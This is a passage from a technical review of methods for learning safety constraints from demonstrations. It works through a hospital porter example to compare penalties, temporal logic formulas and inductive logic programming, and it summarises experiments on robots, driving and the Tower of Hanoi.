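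The number of tasks their proof requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, so smaller rule languages need fewer tasks. At 95% confidence, the proof requires about 46 times as many tasks for all 2⁶⁴⁸ possible sets of bans on that grid as for a library of 1,000 rules. In two of their single-task tests, Kim and colleagues restricted the constraint to a linear function of the robot's speed or position, and the program recovered the true speed limit and the true boundary line. When they added noise to the demonstrators' actions, the program no longer recovered them exactly, but the resulting policies were still safe.

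### Violations inside a model

Another way to get negative examples is to compute them. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents a method that needs no recorded violations or risky practice. The method first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions at random and predicts where they would have led. If the altered stretch would have earned more reward than the original, including the estimated value of where it ends, the method treats it as a violation and trains a neural constraint to reject it.

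As in Chou and colleagues' earlier work on better routes not taken, the reasoning is that an optimal demonstrator would have followed the altered stretch if it were safe. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is optimal over all possible routes, not just better than small variations, and that the predictions are right, but neither assumption will hold exactly in practice.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for an earlier method that also used data containing possible violations. They marked the highest-scoring 15% of each map as forbidden for every method, so the comparison shows how well each method located the forbidden area, but not how well it could estimate the area's size. On five simulated robots, their method had 35% to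 97% fewer steps in violation than the earlier one, but it earned less reward on three of the robots.

One demonstration could be enough when the form of the rule was known and only a number was missing. On one robot, a related method by the same authors estimated a position limit of −3.0 as −2.98. On another robot with the same limit, it estimated −2.05 from a demonstration that was further from the optimal behaviour the method assumes.

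None of this shows whether the porter's outdoor route is forbidden. That route has a lower reward than the one through the lobby, so a program that looks for higher-reward alternatives will never generate it.

### A ban or a penalty

Liu and colleagues' example of two paths showed that a penalty and a ban can explain the same choice and then lead to different ones when the rewards change. Making the penalty very large solves this problem for an outright ban, since no sensible porter would enter the corridor on red if it meant losing 1,000 points, but not for a soft constraint, which limits an average.

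Suppose the outdoor route is closed, and the ward allows porters to use the corridor on at most 75% of their trips. A perfect optimiser will use it on exactly 75%. IRL has to find a reward function that makes this mixture optimal. The function must give the two routes the same reward, because otherwise the porter should always take the better one. But then using the corridor on every trip is also optimal, and that breaks the limit.

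Lindner and colleagues prove that in some constrained tasks, every reward that IRL could infer has unsafe optimal policies. This is because a constrained task may have only random optimal policies, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic one. They also prove that a single penalty cannot always explain two tasks with the same constraint. If the corridor is better by 2 points on one errand and by 4 on another, the penalty would have to equal both 2 and 4. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the program rescale the learned cost for each task.

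The proof that every inferred reward can have unsafe optimal policies depends on the demonstrator being a perfect optimiser. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a penalty can reproduce the constrained behaviour exactly if the demonstrator's objective includes an entropy bonus, or a similar term that makes the best policy unique. They give an example with two options worth 0 and 2 points and a 75% limit on the better one, which matches the corridor and the lobby. At β = 1, a penalty of 0.90 on the corridor has the same effect as the limit. But the penalty is right only for that task, so a single penalty still can't explain two tasks with the same limit:

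| Corridor's advantage | Trips by corridor, no rule | With the 75% limit | With a penalty of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 88% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 points | 98% | 75% | 96% |

The penalty is also harder to check, because someone who reads "corridor: −0.90" can't work out the 75% limit without knowing the rewards and how randomly the porter acts.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that for many purposes the distinction makes learning harder than it needs to be. In neural ICRL, a program learns a cost function, a policy, and a multiplier that sets how heavily the cost counts in the current task. Each depends on the others. If every positive multiple of a candidate cost function is also a candidate, the separate multiplier is redundant, because the program can learn the product of cost and multiplier directly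 as a penalty. The problem then becomes ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known.

They compared this simpler approach with a neural ICRL method on five simulated robots from a standard benchmark, where the hidden rule was usually a limit on position. The basic version had fewer violations on three of four summary statistics. With three changes to stabilise training, it also earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four statistics. On one robot, they replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations with unsafe ones. Both methods still had almost no violations, and the simpler one earned significantly more reward only when 20% of the demonstrations were unsafe.

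These results show that good performance on such tasks doesn't require the extra machinery. They don't show that IRL is better in general, because the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms and the results varied widely between runs. The tests also used limits on position, which are outright bans, so they don't cover the limits on averages that cause the problems in Lindner and colleagues' proofs.

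### When the task changes

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that learning a penalty is more efficient, but find that it transfers badly. They derive upper limits on the number of samples each approach needs. The limit for ICRL is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later. At γ = 0.9, the limit is larger by a factor of 100. ICRL needs more samples because it has to estimate whether each action the demonstrator avoided would have earned more reward. The real gap may be smaller, since these are upper limits and their other constants also differ.

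They prove that, for outright bans, a cost function learned by ICRL keeps the robot out of any state-action pair that counts as a violation in both the old task and the new one. A penalty has no such guarantee, because a larger reward can outweigh it. They tested both in four small grid worlds. The robots learned in worlds where the goal was worth 1 point and 5% of moves went astray, then had to act in worlds where the goal was worth 2 to 15 points and 10% of moves went astray. The penalties led to unsafe routes, while the cost functions from ICRL did not. With soft constraints, ICRL also loses its guarantee, although its cost functions still withstand changes in reward better than penalties do.

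Yue and colleagues added the old penalty, unchanged, to the new reward. Hugessen and colleagues instead recommend using the learned function as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier large enough to enforce it, which Yue and colleagues didn't test. If the goal becomes 15 times as valuable, the program raises the multiplier until the violations stop. In principle this removes the disadvantage, but Hugessen and colleagues trained and tested each robot on the same task. The method also requires the learned cost to be zero everywhere the robot is allowed to go. If a network wrongly assigns a cost of 0.01 to a permitted corridor, the error does little harm at first, but it may keep the robot out of the corridor when the multiplier reaches 1,000.

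The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In an unchanged task, a large enough penalty produces the same behaviour as an outright ban. A fixed penalty can reproduce the effect of a limit on an average only if the demonstrator's choices are somewhat random. In a new task, either kind of penalty needs rescaling, and a robot given only the sum of reward and penalty can't do this because it can't tell which part of the sum is the rule.

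*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) tries to separate constraints from the task reward when both are unknown. It divides an inferred reward into a part for the task and a remainder that penalises violations, and reuses only the remainder. But as Liu and colleagues point out, several combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Adding one point to both the corridor's reward and its penalty doesn't change the porter's behaviour, so the program needs another assumption to choose between these combinations.

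### Failure, or the point of no return

Suppose a car is heading straight for a tree at 20 metres per second and can't swerve. If it can slow down by at most 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so a driver who never hits trees will never be less than 25 metres from one at that speed. Someone who studies recordings of the driver might conclude that the rule is to stay at least 25 metres away at 20 metres per second, when the driver was only trying not to hit the tree.

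Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that this happens in general. They distinguish the failure set, the states in which the car has already hit the tree, from the backward reachable tube, which also includes every state from which the driver can't be sure of avoiding the tree, given the worst possible wind or skid. The tube's size depends on the vehicle. At the same speed, a lorry that brakes half as hard needs 50 metres to stop, so its tube extends twice as far.

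Their lemma considers two drivers with the same goal, one who avoids only the tree and one who avoids the whole tube. Both have the same best policies. A driver who avoids the tube also avoids the tree, which is part of it. A driver who wants to avoid the tree must stay out of the tube as well, because any policy that enters it will end in a crash if the run lasts long enough. Safe demonstrations with that vehicle therefore cannot distinguish the two rules, however many there are.

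The theorem says which of them a learner will return. It describes a program that compares how often an unconstrained policy and the demonstrator visit each state s, and gives the state the cost

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)}$$

where ρ is the frequency of visits. If the learner spends 1% of its time in a state and the demonstrator 2%, the cost is −0.69. If the demonstrator never goes there, the cost is infinite and the state is forbidden. The unconstrained policy has enough randomness to reach every state, and the demonstrator has enough to reach every safe one. The demonstrator never enters the tube, so the forbidden states are exactly the tube.

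The proof assumes a perfect solver and a demonstrator who visits every safe state, so any state left unvisited must be banned rather than merely unwanted. Using many tasks makes it more realistic to assume that every safe state is visited, but it doesn't help to find the tree, because the tube is closed to the same vehicle in every task.

To test the theorem, Qadri and colleagues simulated a simple car avoiding a round obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and turning rate about twice as much as a clumsy one. They collected about 200 demonstrations, with different starting points and goals, and applied Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to each version separately. They also calculated the true tubes directly. The clumsy car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned for each car resembled that car's tube. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They think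 this explains why earlier work, which commonly used agile systems, seemed to recover the obstacles themselves. They tested only one kind of simulated car and one obstacle, but the lemma doesn't depend on this experiment.

The vehicle matters when someone reuses the learned constraint. A car that follows the lorry's rule will stay 50 metres from the tree at 20 metres per second when 25 would do, which is safe but needlessly cautious. Qadri and colleagues say that the same excess caution arises when a clumsy vehicle uses a constraint learned from a moderately agile one. But if the clumsy vehicle's tube contains the agile one's, as they assume, their definitions imply no excess caution. Any route that keeps the lorry out of its own 50-metre tube also keeps it out of the car's 25-metre tube, so the car's rule adds no restriction. The lorry must still plan ahead for its own brakes, because if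 it only checks whether it has entered the car's forbidden zone, it will start braking at 25 metres and hit the tree.

To recover the obstacle itself, Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. For the car and the lorry, this overlap is just the car's tube, so adding the lorry gains nothing. The method helps more when the vehicles have different strengths. If one brakes sharply and another turns sharply, each can escape from some states that trap the other, so the overlap is smaller than either tube. Taking the overlap also removes false bans that appear in only some of the learned constraints, but it loses any part of the tree that even one of them misses.

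### Whether a smaller rule language helps

The theorem assumes the program can choose any function of the state, so it doesn't apply directly to a readable rule language, which is much narrower. For example, a language that can ban positions but can't refer to speed or direction can't express the 25-metre rule, because the same position is safe at walking pace. If drivers have parked beside the tree, the program can't ban the ground next to it, and the smallest ban that explains their detours may cover only the tree itself.

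This avoids the theorem but not the lemma. The demonstrations still fit both rules, and the designer has chosen between them by leaving speed out of the vocabulary. That choice would be wrong if the real rule were "slow down near trees". Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on how the vehicle moves. They add that the new vehicle would have to be able to match the demonstrator's behaviour in those features.

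Even when rules can only refer to positions, an inferred rule can ban more than the obstacle. For example, a drone that can't hover might fly at a fixed height past a dead-end canyon too narrow to turn round in. It could never fly in and come out again, so no safe recording would include any position in the canyon. A program that infers banned positions may therefore ban the open air in the canyon along with the rock. A helicopter using this rule would stay out unnecessarily, since it can hover and turn in place.

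Preferring short rules doesn't always help either. Suppose a one-way lane leads only to a river. On a map of cells, a program can ban the first cell of the lane or the river at the end. Each ban is one entry, and if runs last long enough to reach the river, both rule out exactly the same trips and so make the demonstrations equally likely. But if the council later builds a turning place halfway along, a robot with the first ban still can't make deliveries in the lane, while one with the second can. Someone who reads the first ban and knows about the river can correct it, but the program couldn't learn to do so from the old recordings.

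## Rules about order and time

The hospital adds a rule that porters must sign in at the reception desk before they enter the ward corridor. The desk is at the far side of the entrance hall, so a porter crosses the hall, signs in, and crosses back to the corridor. No list of forbidden states can express this rule, because the porter uses the corridor on every correct run. Banning the move from the hall into the corridor doesn't work either, because whether that move is allowed depends on whether the porter has already signed in.

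The methods that learn maps of forbidden places would fail here, as they do when the map omits the light's colour. Scobee and Sastry's greedy search would leave the corridor open, so the robot would skip the desk. Chou, Berenson and Ozay's solver would at least report that no map fits.

A designer can fix this by including in the state whether the porter has signed in. "In the corridor, not signed in" is then an ordinary forbidden state. However, the designer has to know beforehand that signing in matters. Each yes-or-no fact about the past also doubles the number of states, so ten such facts multiply it by 1,024.

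### Writing the rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977 to describe computer programs, can state the rule directly. It combines predicates using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators about time:

| Operator | Meaning | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| always *p* | *p* holds at every step | always not (in the corridor and light red) |
| eventually *p* | *p* holds at some step | eventually at the laboratory |
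| next *p* | *p* holds at the following step | always (if at the desk, next in the hall) |
| *p* until *q* | *q* holds at some step, and *p* holds at every step before it | not in the corridor until signing in |

Researchers call a formula of this kind a specification, and it is true or false of a whole trajectory. A ban on a state is the special case "always not in that state". A formula can also describe a goal, such as reaching the laboratory.

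By the definition above, "not in the corridor until signing in" requires the porter to sign in at some point. A porter who goes through the lobby and never signs in breaks the formula, although the hospital's rule allows the trip. The related operator "release" removes this requirement. "Signing in releases not being in the corridor" means that the porter stays out of the corridor up to and including the moment of signing in, or for the whole run if the porter never signs in.

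Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to continuous measurements and adds time limits, as in "within five seconds of the light turning red, speed is below 1 km/h". It can also give each trajectory a number, called its robustness, that measures the margin by which the trajectory satisfies or breaks the formula.

### Scoring a formula against random behaviour

Any set of demonstrations satisfies many formulas, including the empty rule that allows everything. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) chooses between them by how much more often the demonstrator satisfies each formula than an agent acting at random would.

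They treat the formula as a reward of 1 for any trajectory that satisfies it and 0 for any other, then apply the maximum-entropy principle. Suppose the demonstrator satisfies the formula with probability q and the random agent with probability p. The principle gives no reason to prefer one satisfying trajectory to another, so the model keeps the random agent's proportions within that group and scales the group's total from p to q. Each satisfying trajectory becomes q/p times as likely as under random behaviour, and each violating one (1 − q)/(1 − p) times as likely. If a share q of N demonstrations satisfies the formula, the logarithms add up to

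$$\text{score} = N\left[\,q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\,\right]$$

The bracketed term is the KL divergence between the two success rates. If all formulas are equally plausible at the start, the probability of a formula is roughly proportional to the exponential of its score. A formula and its negation would get the same score, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rule out any formula that the demonstrator satisfies less often than the random agent.

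With twelve demonstrations, the scores look like this:

| Runs that satisfy the formula | Random agent's success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 40% | 11.0 |
| 12 of 12 | 5% | 35.9 |
| 11 of 12 | 5% | 29.6 |
| 7 of 12 | 5% | 13.1 |

When every run satisfies both formulas, the narrow one is about 69 billion times as probable as the broad one. One careless run lowers the narrow formula's score by about six points, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's method it would eliminate the true constraint. But the preference for narrow formulas can be too strong, since a formula that five of the twelve runs break still scores higher than a broader one that none of them breaks.

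When all the runs satisfy the formula, the score is N ln(1/p), as in the search for bans, except that p is now calculated from random behaviour instead of behaviour guided by the nominal reward. The program therefore doesn't need the reward, but it loses the evidence the reward supplied. On the porter's ten red-light runs, a random agent would take each of the three routes a third of the time. "Never use the corridor" and "never go outdoors" then both score 4.1, because the score doesn't account for the corridor being quicker than the outdoor route. "Always use the lobby" scores highest, at 11.0.

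Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the score on a robot in a grid world. The robot already had rules to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. It had to learn from five demonstrations that, after stepping in water, it must visit a drying tile before recharging. The program picked a formula with exactly this meaning from 930 candidates.

The robot could then join the new formula to the old one with "and". Rewards are harder to combine because the result depends on their relative sizes. In the same grid world, without the water, a reward learned by maximum-entropy IRL led the robot safely to a charging tile. After one charging tile was removed, the best path under the same reward went through lava. A formula that forbids lava can't be outweighed this way, although the robot still needs a route that satisfies it.

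### What a search costs and what templates exclude

Finding p is the slow part of the method because an exact answer requires counting how many possible action sequences satisfy the formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reduce the number of counts by recording which formulas imply which others. If the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas and one is stricter, the stricter one scores at least as high, so the program can skip the other. It made 172 counts instead of 930 and took about 95 seconds. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces the underlying model with one suited to random outcomes and introduces an encoding that cuts the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a run.

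Scoring each formula faster doesn't reduce the number of formulas. With four predicates, four one-argument operators (not, next, always, eventually) and three two-argument operators (and, or, until), there are 832 formulas with four symbols, such as "not corridor until desk", and about 406 million with ten. Many of these mean the same thing, but a program also has to detect these duplicates.

Templates avoid most of this search. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, allow only three kinds of clause: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually be complete, or one subtask must come before another. The sign-in rule is the third kind. The program only has to decide which predicates go into which clauses. One of their tests, with five threats to avoid and four places to visit in a single fixed order, had 12,288 possible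 formulas.

They put a prior probability on these formulas and update it with the demonstrations. Each extra clause doubles the likelihood of every run that satisfies the whole formula, as if random behaviour would satisfy any clause half the time. They use this fixed factor instead of calculating how often random behaviour would satisfy the formula. After twelve satisfying runs, one extra clause multiplies the odds by 4,096. This method is quick and needs no model of the environment, but it gives a clause that is nearly impossible to break as much credit as one that takes effort to obey.

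Shah and colleagues recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. The true rules were to keep away from the centrepiece, place the required items, and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With one prior, the formula for these rules was always among the program's five most probable. With another prior, which favoured long chains of subtasks, the most probable formula also required the fork to go down before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, but people used it in all but four demonstrations.

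Inference took 10 to 90 minutes in the simulated tests, depending on the number of demonstrations. A competing program without these templates took 33 minutes to search formulas of three clauses and found none of the rules about order or completion. With five clauses, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

Using templates saves work but excludes every rule that doesn't fit them. "After stepping in water, don't recharge until dry" and "Whenever the alarm sounds, leave the corridor" don't fit, because each obligation begins partway through a run, every time the robot gets wet or the alarm sounds. A program limited to Shah and colleagues' clauses would return the best approximation it could build, without a warning that the real rule was missing.

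### Effort as evidence of a rule

A demonstrator's effort can also show that a formula is too loose. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assume that people satisfy the formula close to as efficiently as possible. If a porter walks to both the desk and the pharmacy, the rule can't be "visit the desk or the pharmacy", since one visit would have been enough. The program proposes a formula, looks for a more efficient trajectory that satisfies it, and requires the next formula to reject any such trajectory it finds. It also learns the boundaries of the relevant places at the same time, and under mild assumptions it returns the shortest formula that fits.

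The order of two visits is harder to learn. If the desk is nearer than the pharmacy, an efficient porter goes there first whether or not a rule requires it. The order becomes evident only when following it makes the trip longer, for example when a porter comes in by the back door and walks past the pharmacy to reach the desk. Even then, the program has to establish that no shorter trip would have satisfied the rule. Checking every possible trip takes a lot of computation, so Chou and colleagues also define a weaker test that checks only small changes to the demonstration. In their example, the weaker test can't recover the order even from the run with the detour.

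The method in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) makes no assumption about effort and needs neither a reward nor a model of the environment. The user sets a maximum size for the formula. Among the formulas within that limit that all the examples satisfy, the program looks for one that is as strict as possible, meaning that no other candidate allows only some of what it allows. Several formulas may qualify, but the program returns only one. Without the size limit, the strictest formula would list the examples. The limit therefore determines how far the rule generalises, and the user can't work out the right limit from the examples.

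Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can be sure of ever settling on the true rule from positive examples alone when the class of rules is as rich as LTL. It is also hard to check whether one formula is stricter than another. The shortest sequence that distinguishes two formulas of size n can have up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. For formulas as small as the sign-in rule, that limit is over four billion steps. Roy and colleagues capped the length at eight steps in their faster program, so it loses its guarantee.

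They generated 10,000 sequences from each of 12 common patterns and had the program recover the formulas. The recovered formula was at least as strict as the true one in five cases and allowed something the true one forbids in the other seven. From simulated drone flights, the program learned that "a change in yaw angle is always accompanied by a change in roll angle". This is true and easy to read, but it describes how the aircraft turns. A person still has to decide which of the regularities the program finds are rules.

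### A game between formulas and a learner

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) searches for formulas without templates and uses the nominal reward to supply the missing examples of violations. Like Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, it is a game that alternates between finding a constraint and training a learner under it, but the constraint is a formula.

For the sign-in rule, the learner would first go straight to the corridor. The search would then look for a formula that is true of the porter's runs and false of the learner's. If it found "eventually sign in", the learner might visit the corridor first and the desk afterwards. That formula would then be true of both the learner's runs and the porter's, and only a formula that specified the order would distinguish them.

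The search is a genetic algorithm, which builds new candidates from the best of the old ones. It represents each formula as a tree with operators at the inner nodes and simple comparisons, such as "distance to red > θ", at the leaves. It makes new formulas by swapping branches between two trees, replacing or deleting a node, or inserting an operator, and it tunes the thresholds θ separately for each tree. A formula's fitness is the share of the learner's trajectories that violate it, minus a penalty for size. If one demonstration violates the formula, its fitness is zero, which makes the method as vulnerable to a careless demonstrator as Scobee and Sastry's.

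Training the learner again requires memory, because a robot that sees only its current position can't tell whether it has signed in. The program converts the formula into a small automaton whose state records what matters about the past, and adds that state to the robot's own, so a designer no longer has to guess which facts to remember. The program can still check a run against the formula only when the run ends, so it spreads the penalty for a violation evenly over all the steps.

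Cho and colleagues used four simulated tasks:

- move to a goal, always avoiding red areas, and avoiding blue ones until reaching green (20 demonstrations)
- visit red, green and blue in that order (20)
- wipe a surface with a roller, pressing hard enough between two points and not touching it elsewhere (100)
- push a thin peg into a shallow hole while keeping the right contacts at each stage (100)

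The method had a lower violation rate on every task than three methods that learn constraints on single states and actions, including Kim and colleagues', and two that imitate behaviour in stages. Its rate on the first task was still 32.5%. The three constraint-learning methods did much worse because they can't represent order.

The harder test used new surroundings: a navigation area 1.5 times as large with different regions, wavy surfaces to wipe, and holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, compared with at most 10 in training. Every competing method broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs on every task, except for an imitation method on the wiping task, which had fewer violations because it often got stuck at the start. Cho and colleagues' method again did best, but it broke the rule in 63.3% of runs on the peg task.

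A run counts as failed if it breaks the rule at even a single step, and most of the violations on the peg task were small. The learned formula may also not be the main cause of the failures. When Cho and colleagues looked only at trajectories that obeyed an example of the learned formula, 11.2% of them broke the true rule on the peg task. Much of the 63.3% therefore probably comes from the robot not fully obeying its formula. With a neural constraint, it would be much harder to tell whether the rule was wrong or the robot had failed to obey it.

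A reader can compare the learned formulas with the true ones. On the first task, the true rule kept the agent more than 0.2 from red at all times and more than 0.25 from blue until it came within 0.08 of green. The program learned thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. It also put the whole requirement about red inside the "until", which makes no difference on most runs but means an agent that starts on green could enter red. For the task with three visits, the program returned "((eventually blue) until green) until red". This enforces the order red, green, blue in almost every case, but it is easy to misread.

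Cho and colleagues tested the peg formula on a real robot arm, with holes tilted at 90, 60 and −25 degrees. The arm inserted the peg and kept stable contact at all three angles, but they report no success rates. Only the formula carried over from the simulation, and the arm needed four hours of practice for each hole to learn the movement.

### Learning to score driving plans

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) trains a formula by gradient descent, the method used for neural networks, instead of trying formulas one after another as genetic search does. Another program proposes 15 possible trajectories for a self-driving car's next few seconds, and the learned rules choose between them by giving each a score.

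To make a formula trainable, the method replaces true and false with numbers between −1 and 1. "Always" becomes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum, while "and" and "or" become the minimum and maximum of two values. Wherever the formula needs an operator, the program starts with a weighted mixture of the options and adjusts the weights to raise the scores of recorded human driving. After training, it keeps the option with the largest weight and simplifies the result into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this".

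The recordings contain only good driving, so the easiest way for a rule to score highly is to accept everything. To prevent this, the learning method tightens the rules' thresholds a little at every step and favours "and" over "or". When Xiong and colleagues switched off either of these pressures, all the learned rules were trivial in each of ten trials, whereas none were trivial with both at suitable strengths. They argue that the pressures remove only spurious rules, because the recordings will keep reinforcing the genuine ones. But the tightening stops only when recorded driving counteracts it, so the rules may also reject safe behaviour that the recorded drivers seldom needed.

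One learned rule requires the car to stay in the drivable area. Another requires a comfortable ride whenever the time to a possible collision stays safe, so it allows hard braking in an emergency. A third allows a car to exceed the speed limit only if it overtakes at some point. In recordings with little overtaking, the learned rule was sometimes just a speed limit. The rule with the overtaking exception describes what drivers do, which the law may not permit.

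In simulated driving, where 1 is the best possible score, the learned rules averaged 0.92 when other cars followed their recorded paths and 0.93 when they reacted. Rules written by experts scored 0.90 and 0.91, and a neural network trained to score plans got 0.79 and 0.81. The learned rules scored higher than the network in all nine types of traffic situation. With recorded traffic, they scored higher than the experts' rules in five types, the same in two and lower in two. With reactive traffic, they scored higher in six, the same in two and lower in one. The simulated car knew where every other vehicle would be for the next four seconds, so the scores are weak evidence of how the rules would perform on a real road.

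The readable result also depended on 83 predicates that Xiong and colleagues designed with help from a language model and checked by hand. The program can only find relations between these predicates. It extracted 124 rules, and although each one is short, a reviewer has to consider how they work together.

The fixed structure also excludes the sign-in rule. Xiong and colleagues leave out "until", arguing that "*p* until *q*" can be written as "eventually *q*, and always (*p* or *q*)". That version is stricter because it requires the porter to be either outside the corridor or at the desk at every step, so the porter could not enter the corridor even after signing in. No combination of "always", "eventually", "and", "or" and "not" can express the rule with only the predicates "in the corridor" and "at the desk". A designer could add the predicate "has already signed in", but would have to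 know beforehand that the order matters.

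## Rules with objects, conditions and exceptions

The red-light rule has so far concerned a single corridor. If the hospital has twenty corridors, each with its own light, LTL needs a separate formula for each of them, and someone has to add another whenever a corridor opens. A logic program can state the rule once, because its predicates can refer to any object of a kind:

```
forbidden(Run) :- enters(Run, Corridor), red(Run, Corridor), not emergency(Run).
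```

Logicians call this a clause. The part before ":-" is true whenever everything after it is true, and the capitalized words stand for any run and any corridor. The clause forbids a run that enters a corridor while that corridor's light is red, unless the run is an emergency.

Here "not emergency" means the program can't prove that the run is an emergency, so a robot with no information about its run will stay out of the corridor on red. If the designer had ended the clause with "routine(Run)" instead, the same robot would go in, because it couldn't prove that the run was routine.

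### Learning a clause from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) finds such clauses automatically. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which describes a tool for learning legal decisions, puts the aim as finding rules that explain the given examples in the context of background knowledge. The background knowledge B contains facts and rules that the learner takes for granted. The learner also gets a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻, and looks for a set of clauses H, the hypothesis, such that

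$$B \cup H \models e \;\text{ for every } e \in E^{+}, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \;\text{ for every } e \in E^{-}$$

The learned clauses must meet two conditions. Together with the background knowledge, they must entail every positive example (completeness) and none of the negative ones (consistency). Several sets of clauses usually meet both conditions, and most programs prefer the shortest. A designer also lists the predicates that may appear in a clause.

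A program needs at least one forbidden run to learn the porter's clause. Suppose a trainee carries routine samples down the corridor on red and the ward manager objects. The porter also uses the corridor on red once, for a bleeding patient, and nobody objects. The program is learning the predicate "forbidden", so the trainee's run is the positive example and the porter's thirteen runs are the negative ones.

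| A run is forbidden if it ... | Trainee's run | Two green-light runs | Emergency run |
|---|---|---|---|
| enters a corridor | forbidden | wrongly forbidden | wrongly forbidden |
| enters a corridor on red | forbidden | allowed | wrongly forbidden |
| enters a corridor on red and is not an emergency | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

Only the last clause is both complete and consistent. It keeps the ban despite the emergency run and, unlike a soft constraint, includes the reason for the exception.

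The result depends heavily on the background knowledge, though. If it includes who made each run, the shortest complete and consistent clause is "a run is forbidden if a trainee makes it". A second violation, by someone who isn't a trainee, would rule that out. If the emergency was the only night run, "not at night" fits as well as "not an emergency", though a second emergency in daytime would rule out "not at night".

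ILP can also build one definition on another. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), a program learns three predicates for building towers of blocks and adds each to the background knowledge before it learns the next. To handle test towers four blocks high, it must learn a recursive definition, in which a tower is a block together with a smaller tower.

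### Guessing the violations

Obedient demonstrators never supply the trainee's run. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, fill the gap by combining ILP with Scobee and Sastry's way of finding bans. Their program repeats three steps:

1. Much as in the greedy search, find the state-action pair that no demonstrator used but an agent unaware of the rules would use most often, and treat it as a violation.
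2. Use ILP to find a short program that rules out every violation guessed so far and allows everything the demonstrators did.
3. Ban every state-action pair that the program rules out, and start again.

The greedy search would ban only the one pair, but this method can use a single guess to form a rule that bans dozens of pairs, so the next round can look for something new. The method also doesn't need to know the nominal reward. Instead, it gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching a place where a demonstration ended, and 0 otherwise.

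Baert and colleagues first tried the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. An agent that doesn't know this rule soon puts a large disk on a small one. No demonstrator does, so that move becomes the first guessed violation. From such guesses the program learned a single rule:

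```
:- V1 < V2; on(V1,V2).
```

A clause with nothing before the ":-" means that its conditions must never all be true at once. The disks are numbered from largest to smallest, so the rule forbids any disk from being on a smaller one. Three disks can be stacked on three pegs in 60 ways, of which 27 are legal, so a list of forbidden arrangements would need 33 entries. With four disks the list would need 279 entries, but the rule would stay the same.

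The program had a lot of help in this case from its background knowledge, which Baert (2025) prints in full in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*. This knowledge already defined what it means for one disk to be on another, and the program could use only that predicate and three comparisons between disks.

The other tests used simulated road junctions on a 5-by-5 grid. The demonstrators were the traffic simulator's own drivers, not people. At a junction with traffic lights, the program learned thirteen rules. Nine keep cars on the road, and the other four require cars to stop at a red light, one for each direction of approach. If the designer had supplied a predicate such as "the light ahead is red", the program could have learned one rule instead of four.

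The program learned seven rules for a junction without lights, where drivers must give way to the right. One permits only standing still when there is a car on the right. Another forbids driving west. That is correct at this junction, because all the roads are one-way and none leads west, but it isn't a traffic rule. Someone reading the list can see this at once and delete the rule before using the others in another town.

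### What happens when a guess is wrong

The method treats any attractive pair that nobody used as forbidden. With few demonstrations, this is often wrong. In Baert's example, the light happened to be green whenever a car arrived. Because no recorded car ever waited at a red light, the program may learn a rule that forbids being in front of one. That rule stops cars from driving through on red, but only by forbidding them to be there at all, even to wait. False bans became rarer as the number of recorded trips rose towards 50.

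To test whether the rules were useful, Baert and colleagues trained agents to drive through each junction by trial and error. Some agents had no learned rules, some had only the individual bans from the first step, and some had the rules from ILP. Agents with bans or rules could not choose the actions those bans or rules excluded. The table gives the chance of breaking at least one true traffic rule, averaged over 400 agents.

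| | Lights, during training | Lights, after training | Give way, during training | Give way, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned rules | 32% | 3.6% | 13% | 0.43% |
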